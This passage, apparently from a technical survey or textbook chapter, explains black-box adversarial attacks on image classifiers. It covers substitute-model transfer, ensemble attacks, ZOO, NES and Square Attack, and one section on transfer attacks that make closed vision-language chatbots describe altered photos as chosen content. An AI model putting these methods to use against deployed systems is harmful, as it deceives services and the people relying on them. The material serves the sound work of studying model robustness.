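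The low rates in that experiment are partly due to its design. An example that barely crosses the substitute's decision boundary fails on the target if the target's boundary lies slightly further out. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), Demontis, Melis and colleagues therefore use the whole perturbation budget to make the substitute as confident as possible in a wrong answer. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that the share of examples that transfer still ranges from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the data.

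### Transfer across types of model

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow measured transfer between five types of classifier on MNIST digits. They trained five models of each type on separate sets of 10,000 digits and tuned the attacks so that the examples nearly always fooled the model they were made on. At least 49% of the examples transferred between neural networks, compared with at least 94% between logistic regressions. Support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers were more resistant to examples made on other models of their own type.

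They then trained one model of each type on 50,000 digits and tried examples made for one type on the others. Examples made for logistic regression transferred very well, and the support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of them and the decision tree 87.42%. The decision tree was the most vulnerable target, with error rates between 47.20% and 89.29%, and the neural network was the least vulnerable, at between 0.82% and 38.27%. The low end of these ranges is hard to interpret because the attack on decision trees made changes only about a tenth as large as those made by the other attacks. Letting all five models vote gave limited protection, and the vote was still wrong on 44.14% of the examples made for logistic regression.

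An attack computed with another model's gradient can easily fool a decision tree, even though the tree has no gradient of its own. Demontis and colleagues found a likely reason when they inspected random forests (collections of decision trees) that told 8s from 9s. One tree classified an image as an 8 if a certain pixel was above 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An attack that changes almost every pixel will probably cross a threshold like this on every path through the tree. The forests were much more robust in a second experiment, on Android malware, where the attacker could change only a few features of each program.

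### Why the angle between two gradients matters

Suppose $g$ is the gradient of the target's loss at the input $x$, and $\hat g$ is the gradient of the substitute's loss. For a small change $\delta$, the target's loss rises by about $\delta \cdot g$. The attacker can't see $g$, and so chooses the $\delta$ that raises the substitute's loss the most. With an $\ell_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$, that is a step of length $\varepsilon$ along $\hat g$. Demontis and colleagues substitute this step into the first expression and get the rise in the target's loss:

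$$\Delta c \approx \varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g \cdot g}{\|\hat g\|_2} = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_2 \cos\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with the target's parameters would step along $g$ and produce an effect of $\varepsilon\|g\|_2$, so $\cos\theta$ is the fraction of that effect that the transferred step achieves.

The target in this example is the four-pixel classifier from earlier, with weights $(2,-3,1,-1)$. On the original image, $z = 0.4$, so the classifier predicts "cat". The attacker has an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.2 and needs to push $z$ below zero. For models this simple, the gradient always points along the weights or directly against them.

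| Substitute's weights | $\cos\theta$ | Target's $z$ after the attack | Target's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −3, 1, −1), the same as the target's | 1.00 | −0.37 | dog |
| (2, −1, −1, −1) | 0.68 | −0.13 | dog |
| (2, 1, 1, −1) | 0.29 | 0.17 | cat |

The second substitute has the wrong sign on one pixel, but its example still fools the target. The third has the wrong sign on the pixel that affects the target's output most, and its example fails. Doubling the budget would lower $z$ to −0.05, and the example would succeed. This is why transfer attacks need larger changes than attacks with full access to the target.

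The formula also explains why transfer can work better in one direction than the other. The angle is the same in both directions, but $\|g\|_2$ depends only on the target, and some models have much smaller gradients than others. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network normally and another on adversarial examples as well. Examples made on the normal network fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, while examples made on the adversarially trained network fooled the normal one 40.9% of the time.

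### Do different models have similar gradients?

Goodfellow and colleagues expected the gradients to be similar because models trained for the same task learn similar functions. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) illustrates this with two logistic regressions that learned similar weights from different sets of 3s and 7s.

Papernot and colleagues tested the idea on the substitutes they had trained from the target's labels. The fast gradient sign method uses only the signs of the gradient, so they compared signs. For each pixel $i$, they computed how often over $N = 10{,}000$ digits the sign was positive for the substitute ($p_i$), for the target ($q_i$), and for both at once ($r_i$). If the two models' signs were independent, $r_i$ would be close to $p_i q_i$. A chi-square score adds up the departures from this:

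$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(r_i N - p_i q_i N)^2}{p_i q_i N}$$

The substitutes scored between 61,403 and 88,813, and a pair of random sign matrices scored 596. These scores clearly rule out independence, but they are a poor guide to transfer. The substitute with the target's own architecture had the lowest score but transferred best of the nine, while the one with the highest score ranked sixth. The score also counts opposite signs as a departure from independence, though they would be useless to the attacker. Maps of how often the two signs agreed are better evidence. Random matrices agreed close to half the time everywhere in the image. A substitute and its target agreed more often in the centre, where the digit is, and their agreement increased as the substitute was trained.

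Demontis and colleagues directly measured the angle between the gradients of target and substitute models. They trained the two on separate sets of 5,900 digits and made no queries. The larger the cosine of the angle, the closer the transfer attack came to matching an attack with full access, a statistically significant correlation. An attacker who sees probabilities could at least estimate the target's gradient and compare it with the substitute's before attacking, but one who sees only labels has no easy way to measure the angle.

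The evidence is less clear for large image classifiers. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) studied five networks trained on ImageNet and found average cosines between 0.01 and 0.04 for the gradients of different networks. They call these gradients almost orthogonal and conclude that Goodfellow's explanation fails at this scale. That conclusion seems too strong. The networks' inputs have about 150,000 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large have a typical cosine of about 0.003. The measured cosines are small but several times larger than chance.

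Small cosines are also consistent with how large the changes had to be for examples to transfer often. Liu and colleagues measured the root-mean-square change per pixel on a scale from 0 to 255. When the change was about 1.2 to 1.6, the network used to make the examples misclassified all of them, but other networks still classified 84% to 100% correctly. When it was about 23, other networks misclassified 61% to 95%. Random noise of that size caused errors on only 14% to 33% of images.

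### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

Two models do not need identical gradients if many directions lead to a misclassification. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, counted how many perpendicular directions would work for a given input. If a step of length $\varepsilon$ succeeds whenever its cosine with the gradient is at least $\alpha$, then the number of perpendicular directions that succeed is at most

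$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{1}{\alpha^2} \right\rfloor$$

as long as the input has at least that many entries. The reason is that the squared cosines between a vector and a set of perpendicular directions cannot add up to more than 1. If a cosine of 0.2 is enough, there are 25 such directions.

For two fully connected digit networks and an $\ell_2$ budget of 5, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 perpendicular directions that fooled the source model, about 25 of which also fooled the target. Random combinations of the directions fooled the target 89% of the time. The paper highlights the figure of 25, but for convolutional networks the same method found 15 directions on the source and only 2.2 that transferred. Later evidence for shared adversarial directions is mixed. *PubDef* (2023) found some signs of a low-dimensional space of adversarial changes on CIFAR-10, but only for source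 models trained to resist attack.

Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between different models' decision boundaries. They moved in a straight line from a digit until each model changed its label. For most pairs of models, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the digit to the first boundary, so an attacker who goes a little past the substitute's boundary will usually cross the target's as well. Training the target on adversarial examples increased the average gap from 0.32 to 0.63. The distance to the source's boundary was 1.64, so the total was 2.27, still well within the budget of 5.

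Liu and colleagues saw something similar on ImageNet, though they plotted the boundaries for a single photograph of an anemone fish. All five networks stopped recognizing the fish at similar places. One network also had a small hole inside the region it classified correctly. An adversarial example in a hole like this is very close to the original image, but there is no reason to expect it to transfer.

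The simplest attack in Tramèr and colleagues' paper needs no substitute model. The attacker subtracts the average image of a 3 from the average image of a 7 and shifts each digit along this difference, towards the other class. With an $\ell_2$ change of 4, people can still read the digits, though a faint trace of the other digit is sometimes visible. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model and from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network. A convolutional network was more accurate under the attack, at 76%. Much of the transfer in this case must come from the data, since the attack used nothing else.

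Transfer is not inevitable, however. Tramèr and colleagues added two pixels near the centre of images of 3s and 7s. The pixels had opposite signs in every 3 and equal signs in every 7. A linear model can't use this clue, because neither pixel is informative by itself, but a quadratic model can multiply the two and tell the digits apart perfectly. Both models remained easy to fool. Flipping the sign of the two pixels fooled the quadratic model and standard adversarial examples fooled the linear one, but neither change worked on the other model. Without the added pixels, more than 60% of examples transferred between the same two types of model. It is unclear whether any natural dataset behaves like this.

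### Simpler substitutes often work better

A simple substitute model can work better than a complex one. Demontis and colleagues trained a simple and a complex version of each type of model, mostly by varying the penalty on large weights, and adversarial examples from the simple versions transferred better on average. A complex model's loss has many local peaks that depend on its particular training data, and an attacker who climbs the nearest one gets an example that works only on that model. The simple models' losses varied less when the researchers retrained them on fresh data. However, an attacker using a simple substitute has to make larger changes to the input, because a simple model's nearest decision boundary tends to be further away.

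These comparisons used small models and two classes at a time, but they agree with the earlier finding by Juuti and colleagues that making a substitute more complex than its target did not help the attack.

### Targeted attacks and ensembles

An untargeted example transfers if the target model makes any mistake, but a targeted example must lead both models to the same mistake, and with 1,000 classes there are 999 possible mistakes. When Liu and colleagues made targeted examples on one ImageNet network and tried them on another, the second network gave the chosen label to between 0% and 4% of them, and larger changes to the images did not help.

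The plots by Liu and colleagues suggest why. The networks' boundaries lined up close to the original photograph, but further away the networks assigned different labels. When an untargeted example fooled two networks, they agreed on the wrong label less than half the time. In the plotted plane, which contained one network's gradient direction, no network predicted more than 21 of the 1,000 labels, so a single step along a gradient will almost never reach a label chosen in advance.

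Their solution was to attack several models at once. Given $k$ models with probability vectors $J_1, \dots, J_k$ and a target class $t$, the attacker searches for an image that minimizes

$$-\log \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i J_{i,t}(x^*)$$

where the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1. Liu and colleagues made examples on four networks and tested them on the fifth.

| Network left out | Targeted examples that got the chosen label | Untargeted examples that caused an error |
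|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 38% | 100% |
| ResNet-101 | 43% | 99% |
| ResNet-50 | 46% | 98% |
| VGG-16 | 24% | 94% |
| GoogLeNet | 11% | 95% |

Averaging gradients helps because the parts specific to one model tend to cancel, leaving the shared part. If every pair of models has a cosine of 0.02 and their differences are independent, the average gradient of four models has a cosine of about 0.04 with the gradient of a fifth. That doubles the effect of one step, but it cannot explain the whole improvement, because one-step targeted attacks on the ensemble still succeeded at most 1% of the time. The gains came from a 100-step search for an image that all four models place in the chosen class.

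Liu and colleagues also tried their images on Clarifai, a commercial image classifier whose training data and architecture they did not know. Of the targeted examples made on the ensemble, 76% received labels unrelated to the true content and 18% received labels close to the target class. For examples made on a single network, the figures were 57% and 2%. The 18% is a rough figure because Clarifai used its own set of labels, the researchers judged by eye whether a label was close enough, and the test used only 100 images.

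### When the attacker's data differs from the target's

All five of Liu and colleagues' networks were trained on the same ImageNet photographs, which made transfer easier. The images with the 18% success rate on Clarifai had reached the chosen label on ResNet-152 38% of the time. Clarifai's different training data probably contributed to the drop, though its different labels and architecture may also account for part of it.

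*Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022) uses models trained on ImageNet to attack classifiers for other kinds of picture. With four source models and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 10 on the 255-point scale, a classifier for bird species still got 29% of the altered images right, one for car models 46%, and one for photographs of house numbers 86%. The attack was least effective on the house numbers, which look least like ImageNet's pictures. However, accuracy on the small photographs of CIFAR-100 fell to 22%, so the attack was not always weaker on pictures less like ImageNet's. Using four source models instead of one also made this attack stronger.

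The amount of data used to train the substitute seems to matter less than its source. When Demontis and colleagues cut the training set to a fifth of its size, adversarial examples made on their simple substitutes transferred about as well as before.

### Three ways to improve transfer

Since 2017, researchers have mostly tried to stop the attack from fitting the substitute too closely. One approach alters the image at every step before computing the gradient, for example by resizing, padding or brightening it. This filters out adversarial changes that work only at one exact size or brightness, because those depend on details specific to the substitute.

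Another approach stabilizes the gradient so that the attack follows the general slope of the loss and ignores its small bumps. Momentum and VMI-FGSM both take this approach, and VMI-FGSM also uses gradients at points near the current image. *Gradient Aligned Attacks via a Few Queries* (2022) supplements such methods with queries to the target, and reports an average success rate 2.1% to 4.6% higher on other models.

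The third approach replaces the loss. Instead of raising the probability of a class, the attacker picks a picture $x_t$ of the desired content and makes the substitute's internal features for the altered image resemble those for $x_t$:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x_t)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the part of the model that turns an image into a list of features. This helps with attacks on chatbots that accept images, because they answer in free text and the attacker has no fixed list of classes to target.

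### Attacks on closed vision-language models

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) combines input alteration, a feature loss and an ensemble. The substitutes are five open models, including three versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. The attack, IAU-FOA, compares features of the whole image. It also groups the features of small patches and matches each group with a similar group in the target picture. It takes 300 steps with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16/255, or about 0.06, which is nine times the 0.007 that Goodfellow and colleagues used on a photograph.

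The researchers paired 1,000 photographs with 1,000 target pictures. They asked each closed model to describe the altered photograph and the target picture in at most 25 words each. GPT-4o then rated how similar the two descriptions were, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a success. The table compares the attack with the two strongest earlier ones, which the researchers reran with the same substitutes and budget. They tested the last five models in August 2026.

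| Target | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.5% | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 50.6% | 67.5% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 45.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% | 39.0% | 67.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.0% | 62.1% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.3% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
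| GPT-5.6-Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |

The average success rate is 75.0% on the first six models and 66.7% on the newer five. These attacks are targeted and use neither labels nor probabilities from the target model. Almost none of the successes are coincidental matches between descriptions, because the weakest attack in the comparison scored 0.1% under the same rule. Success is easier than on ImageNet, though, because a similar description is enough, whereas a targeted attack on ImageNet must produce one exact label out of 1,000.

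Jia and colleagues chose several of the attack's settings by testing them on the first six closed models with 100 pairs of images, so the newer five models are a fairer test of an attacker who never queries the target. In the same 100-pair experiments, the full attack averaged 85.5%, compared with 67.5% without the changes of brightness and colour, 69.2% without the matching of patches, and 80.0% with equal weights for the five substitutes.

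Older attacks do much worse on current models. The title of the paper that introduced M-Attack gives an "over 90% success rate" against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 (cited in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, 2026). In Jia and colleagues' rerun, M-Attack's success rate ranged from 21.9% on GPT-5.4 to 53.5% on Claude Opus 4.8. Scoring may account for part of the difference, but other work also suggests that newer models are harder to attack. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found small GPT-5 models more robust to transferred examples than small GPT-4.1 models. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) attributes the difficulty of attacking commercial models to a larger gap between them and the open substitutes. Attackers can narrow that gap by using the target's replies during the attack. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026),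 which used this approach, GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described an altered image of a panda as a dog.

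## Attacking with probabilities by estimated gradients and random search

An attacker who receives probabilities doesn't need a substitute model. The attacker can use the target's probabilities to adjust the input step by step until the label changes, so the adversarial example doesn't have to transfer from one model to another. The drawback is that the attack takes many queries, because it starts again with each input.

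### Measuring a gradient two queries at a time

The earlier pixel-by-pixel method only raised each pixel. Moving the pixel both ways gives a more accurate slope:

$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{c(x + h e_i) - c(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $h$ is a small number and $e_i$ is a vector with a 1 for pixel $i$ and 0 for every other pixel. In the four-pixel example, the first pixel is 0.6. With $h = 0.01$, the attacker sends the image with that pixel at 0.61 and then 0.59, and receives probabilities of 0.6035 and 0.5939 for "cat". The losses are 0.50504 and 0.52109, which give a slope of −0.803. Backpropagation gives the same figure to three decimals, while a one-sided estimate using only the upward step gives −0.798. The error of the two-sided estimate shrinks with $h^2$, while that of the one-sided estimate shrinks only with $h$.

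This requires two queries per entry of the input. Inception-v3, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, has inputs with 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 entries, so one full gradient requires 536,406 queries. An attack may need hundreds of gradients.

### ZOO

Chen and colleagues made finite differences practical with an attack called ZOO, for "zeroth order optimization", meaning optimization that uses only a function's values. They adapted the Carlini–Wagner attack, one of the strongest attacks with full access at the time. It searches for an image $x^*$ that minimizes the size of the change plus a weighted loss for the target class $t$:

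$$\|x^* - x\|_2^2 + a \cdot \max\Big\{\max_{i \neq t} \ln F_i(x^*) - \ln F_t(x^*),\; 0\Big\}$$

The second term reaches zero once $t$ is the most probable class, and from then on the attacker only shrinks the change. The original attack computes this term from logits, which a black-box attacker cannot see. But the difference between two log probabilities equals the difference between the corresponding logits, because a network turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, which cancels in the subtraction. An attacker with the full probability vector can therefore compute the same loss as an attacker with the parameters, and lacks only its gradient.

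The logarithm also matters because well-trained networks often put nearly all the probability on one class. For a photograph of a bagel, Inception-v3 gave "bagel" a probability of 97.0% and "grand piano" 0.0006%. If a small change to the image doubled the probability of "grand piano", the gap between the two probabilities would barely change, but the gap between their logarithms would fall from 12.0 to 11.3. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) measured the effect in a newer attack with a very similar loss. On CIFAR-10, their attack needed 579 queries on average with plain probabilities and 107 with logarithms.

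ZOO avoids full gradients by coordinate descent. In each iteration it picks 128 entries of the input at random, estimates their slopes with 256 queries, and updates those entries immediately. It relies on three further tricks for large images:

- The attacker searches for a small grid of changes, such as 32 × 32 × 3, and enlarges it to the size of the image. This leaves 3,072 numbers to find instead of 268,203.
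- If progress stalls, the attacker switches to a finer grid, first 64 × 64 and then 128 × 128.
- On the finer grids, the attacker samples more often from regions where the changes so far are largest, which tend to be near the main object.

With a limit of 1,500 iterations (384,000 queries) per photograph, ZOO made Inception-v3 mislabel 88.9% of 150 ImageNet photographs. The changes were about three times as large in the $\ell_2$ norm as those of the attack with full access. Chen and colleagues then tried to make the model label the bagel, on which the untargeted attack had failed, as a grand piano. They succeeded after 15,227 iterations, or about 3.9 million queries, but never when the attack used the finest grid from the start. In the successful attack, "grand piano" had a probability of just over 0.6%, which was enough to rank first among the 1,000 classes.

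### ZOO against substitute models

On smaller images, Chen and colleagues compared ZOO with the substitute attack of Papernot and colleagues. They gave the substitute model the same architecture as the target, which should have helped the substitute attack. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

| Attack | MNIST, any wrong class | MNIST, chosen class | CIFAR-10, any wrong class | CIFAR-10, chosen class |
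|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner with full access | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Substitute, fast gradient sign method | 40.6% | 7.5% | 76.1% | 11.5% |
| Substitute, Carlini–Wagner | 33.3% | 26.7% | 25.3% | 5.3% |
| ZOO | 100% | 98.9% | 100% | 96.8% |

ZOO nearly matched the attack with full access, and its changes were almost as small: an average $\ell_2$ norm of 0.200 against 0.180 for untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10. The gap between ZOO and the substitutes is widest for chosen classes, where transfer is weakest. (The 76.1% is less impressive than it looks. It comes from an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.4, which is huge for a colour photograph and might cause many errors in any direction.)

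However, ZOO was allowed far more queries than the substitute attack. The substitute attack started from 150 images and went through five rounds of augmentation, for a total of about 4,800 queries. ZOO could use up to 768,000 queries on a single digit for one value of the weight $a$, and it tried up to nine values. The paper reports running times instead of queries, and the substitute attack is also faster for large numbers of images. It took 6.16 minutes to train on MNIST and then 0.002 seconds per digit, while ZOO took 1.38 minutes per digit. The results show that an attacker with probabilities and a nearly unlimited number of queries can avoid the losses from transfer, but not that probabilities are better when queries are scarce.

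### Random directions instead of single pixels

Ilyas and colleagues cut the number of queries by changing all the pixels at once. The attacker draws a vector $u_i$ of random numbers from a normal distribution, one for each entry of the image, and queries the target at $x + hu_i$ and $x - hu_i$. After $n$ such pairs, the estimated gradient of the target class's probability is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2nh}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[F_t(x + h u_i) - F_t(x - h u_i)\big]\, u_i$$

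The bracket, divided by $2h$, is roughly the slope along $u_i$. The attacker adds up the random directions, each weighted by its slope, which is negative if the probability falls in that direction. This is a form of natural evolution strategies (NES), a general method for optimizing without derivatives. It estimates the gradient of the average probability over noisy copies of the image, which is close to the gradient at the image itself when $h$ is small. Ilyas and colleagues used $h = 0.001$.

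Querying in opposite pairs is called antithetic sampling. Both replies contain the same large constant, $F_t(x)$, which cancels when the attacker subtracts one from the other. Without the pairing, that constant would multiply every random vector and add noise much larger than the small changes the attacker wants to measure.

Ilyas and colleagues used only 50 queries to estimate each gradient, which has 268,203 entries. A rough calculation shows why this works. If all entries of the true gradient are equally large, an estimate from 25 pairs of queries has the right sign for only about 50.4% of them. But the attacker then changes every entry of the image by the same small amount, and the entries that move the right way outnumber the others by about 2,000. Using the same 50 queries to test one entry at a time would reveal 25 signs with near certainty, but the attacker could then move only those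 25 entries.

The advantage of random directions over random pixels depends on the norm. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, moving every pixel by a given amount uses no more of the budget than moving one pixel by that amount. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the same calculation gives random directions no advantage. Ilyas and colleagues say their method is two to three orders of magnitude more efficient than ZOO, but they didn't test the two side by side, partly because ZOO minimizes the $\ell_2$ norm.

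To use the estimate, the attacker takes a small step in the direction of its signs and clips the result so that no pixel is more than $\varepsilon$ from the original:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \text{clip}\big(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\text{sgn}(\hat g),\; x - \varepsilon,\; x + \varepsilon\big)$$

On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a randomly chosen target class and a perturbation limit of 0.05, the attack fooled Inception-v3 99.2% of the time. It took a median of 11,550 queries, or about 230 steps.

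### An attack with partial scores

This method needs the target class's score from the first query, but a model that returns only some of its scores usually leaves that class out. For instance, if the target class is "dog", a photograph of skiers gets no score for it.

Ilyas and colleagues get around this by starting at the other end, with a photograph of a dog. The target class is then at the top of the list from the start, and the attacker has to make the image look like the skiers without losing the label. The attack alternates between two steps:

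1. Reduce the permitted distance from the photograph of the skiers and clip every pixel to fit, as long as "dog" stays among the returned classes.
2. Raise the score for "dog" with a step along the NES estimate, to make room for the next reduction.

The distance starts at 0.5 and falls by 0.001 at a time. A pixel that is 0.9 in the dog picture and 0.2 in the skiing picture is first clipped to 0.7, and is at most 0.25 when the distance reaches 0.05. If a step pushes "dog" off the list, the attacker tries a smaller step. If even very small steps fail, the attacker increases the distance again and then reduces it more slowly.

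The attack works even if the target returns only the top class and its score. It reached the chosen class for 93.6% of the ImageNet photographs, with a median of 49,624 queries. The score falls as the image nears the boundary, so the attacker can tell that the boundary is close before the label changes.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried the attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that labels photographs. This was a harder target than the Google service that Papernot and colleagues had attacked, where they had trained the model themselves on digits. Google had trained Cloud Vision on its own data and published no list of its classes. The service returned a varying number of labels, with confidence scores that did not add up to one. For a photograph of skiers, the original labels included "skiing" and "ski" but not "dog". With a budget of 0.1, the altered photograph still looked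 like skiers, but the top labels were "dog" at 91%, "dog like mammal" at 87% and "snow" at 84%. The demonstration covers only one photograph, so it gives no success rate for the service. It also used twice the budget of the ImageNet tests, and the paper does not report the number of queries.

### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, do not estimate a gradient at all. Their attack makes a random change, queries the target once, and keeps the change if it helped. To judge this it uses the margin loss, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The loss is negative once the target misclassifies the image. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the steps are:

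1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each of the three colour channels up or down by $\varepsilon$ at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position. At first it covers 5% of the image.
3. Within the square, set the change in each colour channel to $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ at random, the same for every pixel in the square.
4. Query the target. Keep the new square if the margin loss fell, and otherwise undo it.
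5. Repeat from step 2 until the label changes, and halve the area of the squares at fixed points along the way.

For a 299 × 299 image and a limit of 10,000 queries, the side of the square shrinks from 67 pixels to 4.

A run on the four-pixel classifier might use $\varepsilon = 0.1$, with single pixels or neighbouring pairs as the "squares". The random start changes the pixels by $(+,+,-,-)$, which gives a margin loss of 0.15. The attacker then sets the first two pixels to $(-,-)$, but the loss rises to 0.24, so the attacker undoes the change. Next, the attacker sets only the first pixel to $-$. The loss falls to −0.05, and the label changes to "dog". The attack takes three queries and doesn't estimate a gradient.

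Two design choices explain most of the attack's efficiency. Successful $\ell_\infty$ attacks usually end with nearly every pixel changed by the maximum allowed amount, so Square Attack keeps every pixel at that limit from the start, whereas a gradient attack approaches it in small steps. Square Attack also changes pixels in squares, which suit the small square filters of convolutional networks. A filter's output can change most when the altered pixels fill its whole window. A 6 × 6 square contains 16 complete 3 × 3 windows, whereas a 3 × 12 strip with the same area contains 10. In tests on the network ResNet-50, the attack needed 401 queries on average when it changed scattered pixels with independent signs, 153 with squares and independent signs, and 73 with squares of uniform colour.

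The next table compares Square Attack with two other attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries per photograph. Bandits estimates gradients and carries each estimate over to the next step. SignHunter flips the sign of the perturbation on whole blocks of pixels and keeps the flips that help. The query counts exclude failed attacks.

| Target | Square Attack, success | Average queries | Median queries | SignHunter, average | Bandits, average |
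|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 99.7% | 197 | 24 | 471 | 957 |
| ResNet-50 | 100% | 73 | 11 | 129 | 727 |
| VGG-16 | 100% | 31 | 1 | 95 | 394 |

The median of 1 for VGG-16 means the random stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the photographs. An attacker with only labels could have done the same, so these low medians partly reflect how fragile the networks are to stripes at this budget. The changes are visible at 0.05. At a budget of 4/255, or about 0.016, they are hard to see, and the median for VGG-16 rises to 115. For Inception-v3 it rises to 391, and the attack fails on 5.4% of photographs.

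Targeted attacks need more queries because a random square seldom helps one particular class. Square Attack reached a chosen class on Inception-v3 every time, with a median of 2,859 queries, about a quarter of the NES figure for the same network and budget. The margin loss compares the chosen class with the highest-scoring other class. With 1,000 classes, that other class keeps changing, so successive squares tend to cancel each other out. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore used $-\ln F_t$ for targeted attacks, which depends on all the scores.

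The attack is weaker under an $\ell_2$ budget, where enlarging the change in one place means reducing it elsewhere. It failed in 33.5% of targeted $\ell_2$ attacks on Inception-v3, while Bandits failed in 24.5%.

### Newer attacks with scores

Square Attack is still hard to beat. *BlackboxBench*, a comparison of 29 query attacks by Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), ranks it first among random-search attacks, and the only score-based attacks in the comparison that do better also use a substitute model. Yatsura, Metzen and Hein (2021), in *Meta-Learning the Search Distribution of Black-Box Random Search Based Adversarial Attacks*, trained a small network to choose the sizes and colours of the squares, and report improvements of up to 20%. The squares seem to matter more than the search procedure. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution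 strategies* (2025) kept the squares but replaced the random search with another optimizer, and did slightly worse on ImageNet, with a 1.2% failure rate and an average of 227 queries, compared with 0.3% and 197 for Square Attack.

The attack by Krone and colleagues, called RIBA, makes more use of each reply. For each image, it trains a very small neural network on the replies so far to predict the loss from the perturbation. Between one query and the next, it uses these predictions to improve its perturbations 120 times. The small network in effect substitutes for the target around a single image.

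| Target | RIBA, success | Average queries | Median queries | Square Attack, success | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 100% | 107 | 50 | 100% | 147 | 67 |
| Inception-v3 on ImageNet | 99.2% | 239 | 66 | 99.6% | 221 | 31 |
| ViT-B/16 on ImageNet | 100% | 311 | 79 | 99.9% | 204 | 102 |

RIBA is clearly ahead only on ResNet-18, the model on which Krone and colleagues tuned its settings. Square Attack's median on ViT-B/16 is more than three times its median on Inception-v3, perhaps because its designers chose the stripes to fool convolutional networks. ViT-B/16 is a transformer, which divides the image into patches instead of sliding filters across it.

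GS-PowerHP, from *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025), makes much smaller changes than Square Attack but succeeds less often on ImageNet. *GSBA$^K$* (2025) presents an attack designed to change several of the top labels at once. It outperforms the previous best attack of that kind, and its lead is largest when the permitted change is small.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, drop the limit on pixel changes and use a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. The attack partly converts the photograph into noise and uses the model to rebuild it. At each step it queries the target and adjusts the model's internal representation of the image towards a wrong label. With 720 queries per photograph, the average accuracy of eleven ImageNet classifiers fell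 to 12.1%, and to 6.1% when the attack also steered the generator towards the class the target scored second highest. The attacker also needs the scores to identify that class.

In this setting, the usual ranking of methods was reversed. Gradient estimators such as NES reduced the classifiers' accuracy to between 12% and 13%, while an adapted Square Attack reduced it to 24.1%. Square-shaped changes probably lose their advantage here because the generator's internal code is not an image that a filter scans. These figures are hard to compare with the others because the attack limits changes to the internal code but not to the pixels, and the paper uses a statistical measure of how natural the images look.

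### When the scores mislead the attacker

All these attacks rely on small improvements in the input changing the scores, but often the scores don't change. If the four-pixel classifier had $z = 20$, the probability of "cat" would be 0.999999998, which single-precision arithmetic stores as exactly 1. Small changes to the image would leave it at 1. The probability of "dog", about 0.000000002, would still change measurably, and its logarithm would change by a useful amount. An attacker with the full vector can therefore make progress when an attacker with only the top score cannot. But if the service rounds to four decimals, the probability of "dog" becomes 0 and its logarithm is useless.

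Rounding also affects less confident models. In the original example, with scores rounded to two decimals and $h = 0.01$, the attacker would still see the probability change from 0.60 to 0.59 for the first pixel. For the third and fourth pixels, which have smaller weights, both replies would be 0.60 and the estimated slope would be zero. With $h = 0.1$, the replies for the third pixel would be 0.62 and 0.57, which is enough to recover the slope's sign. The attacker must therefore take larger steps, but rounding alone is a weak obstacle unless it is very coarse. Square Attack already takes the largest steps the budget allows.

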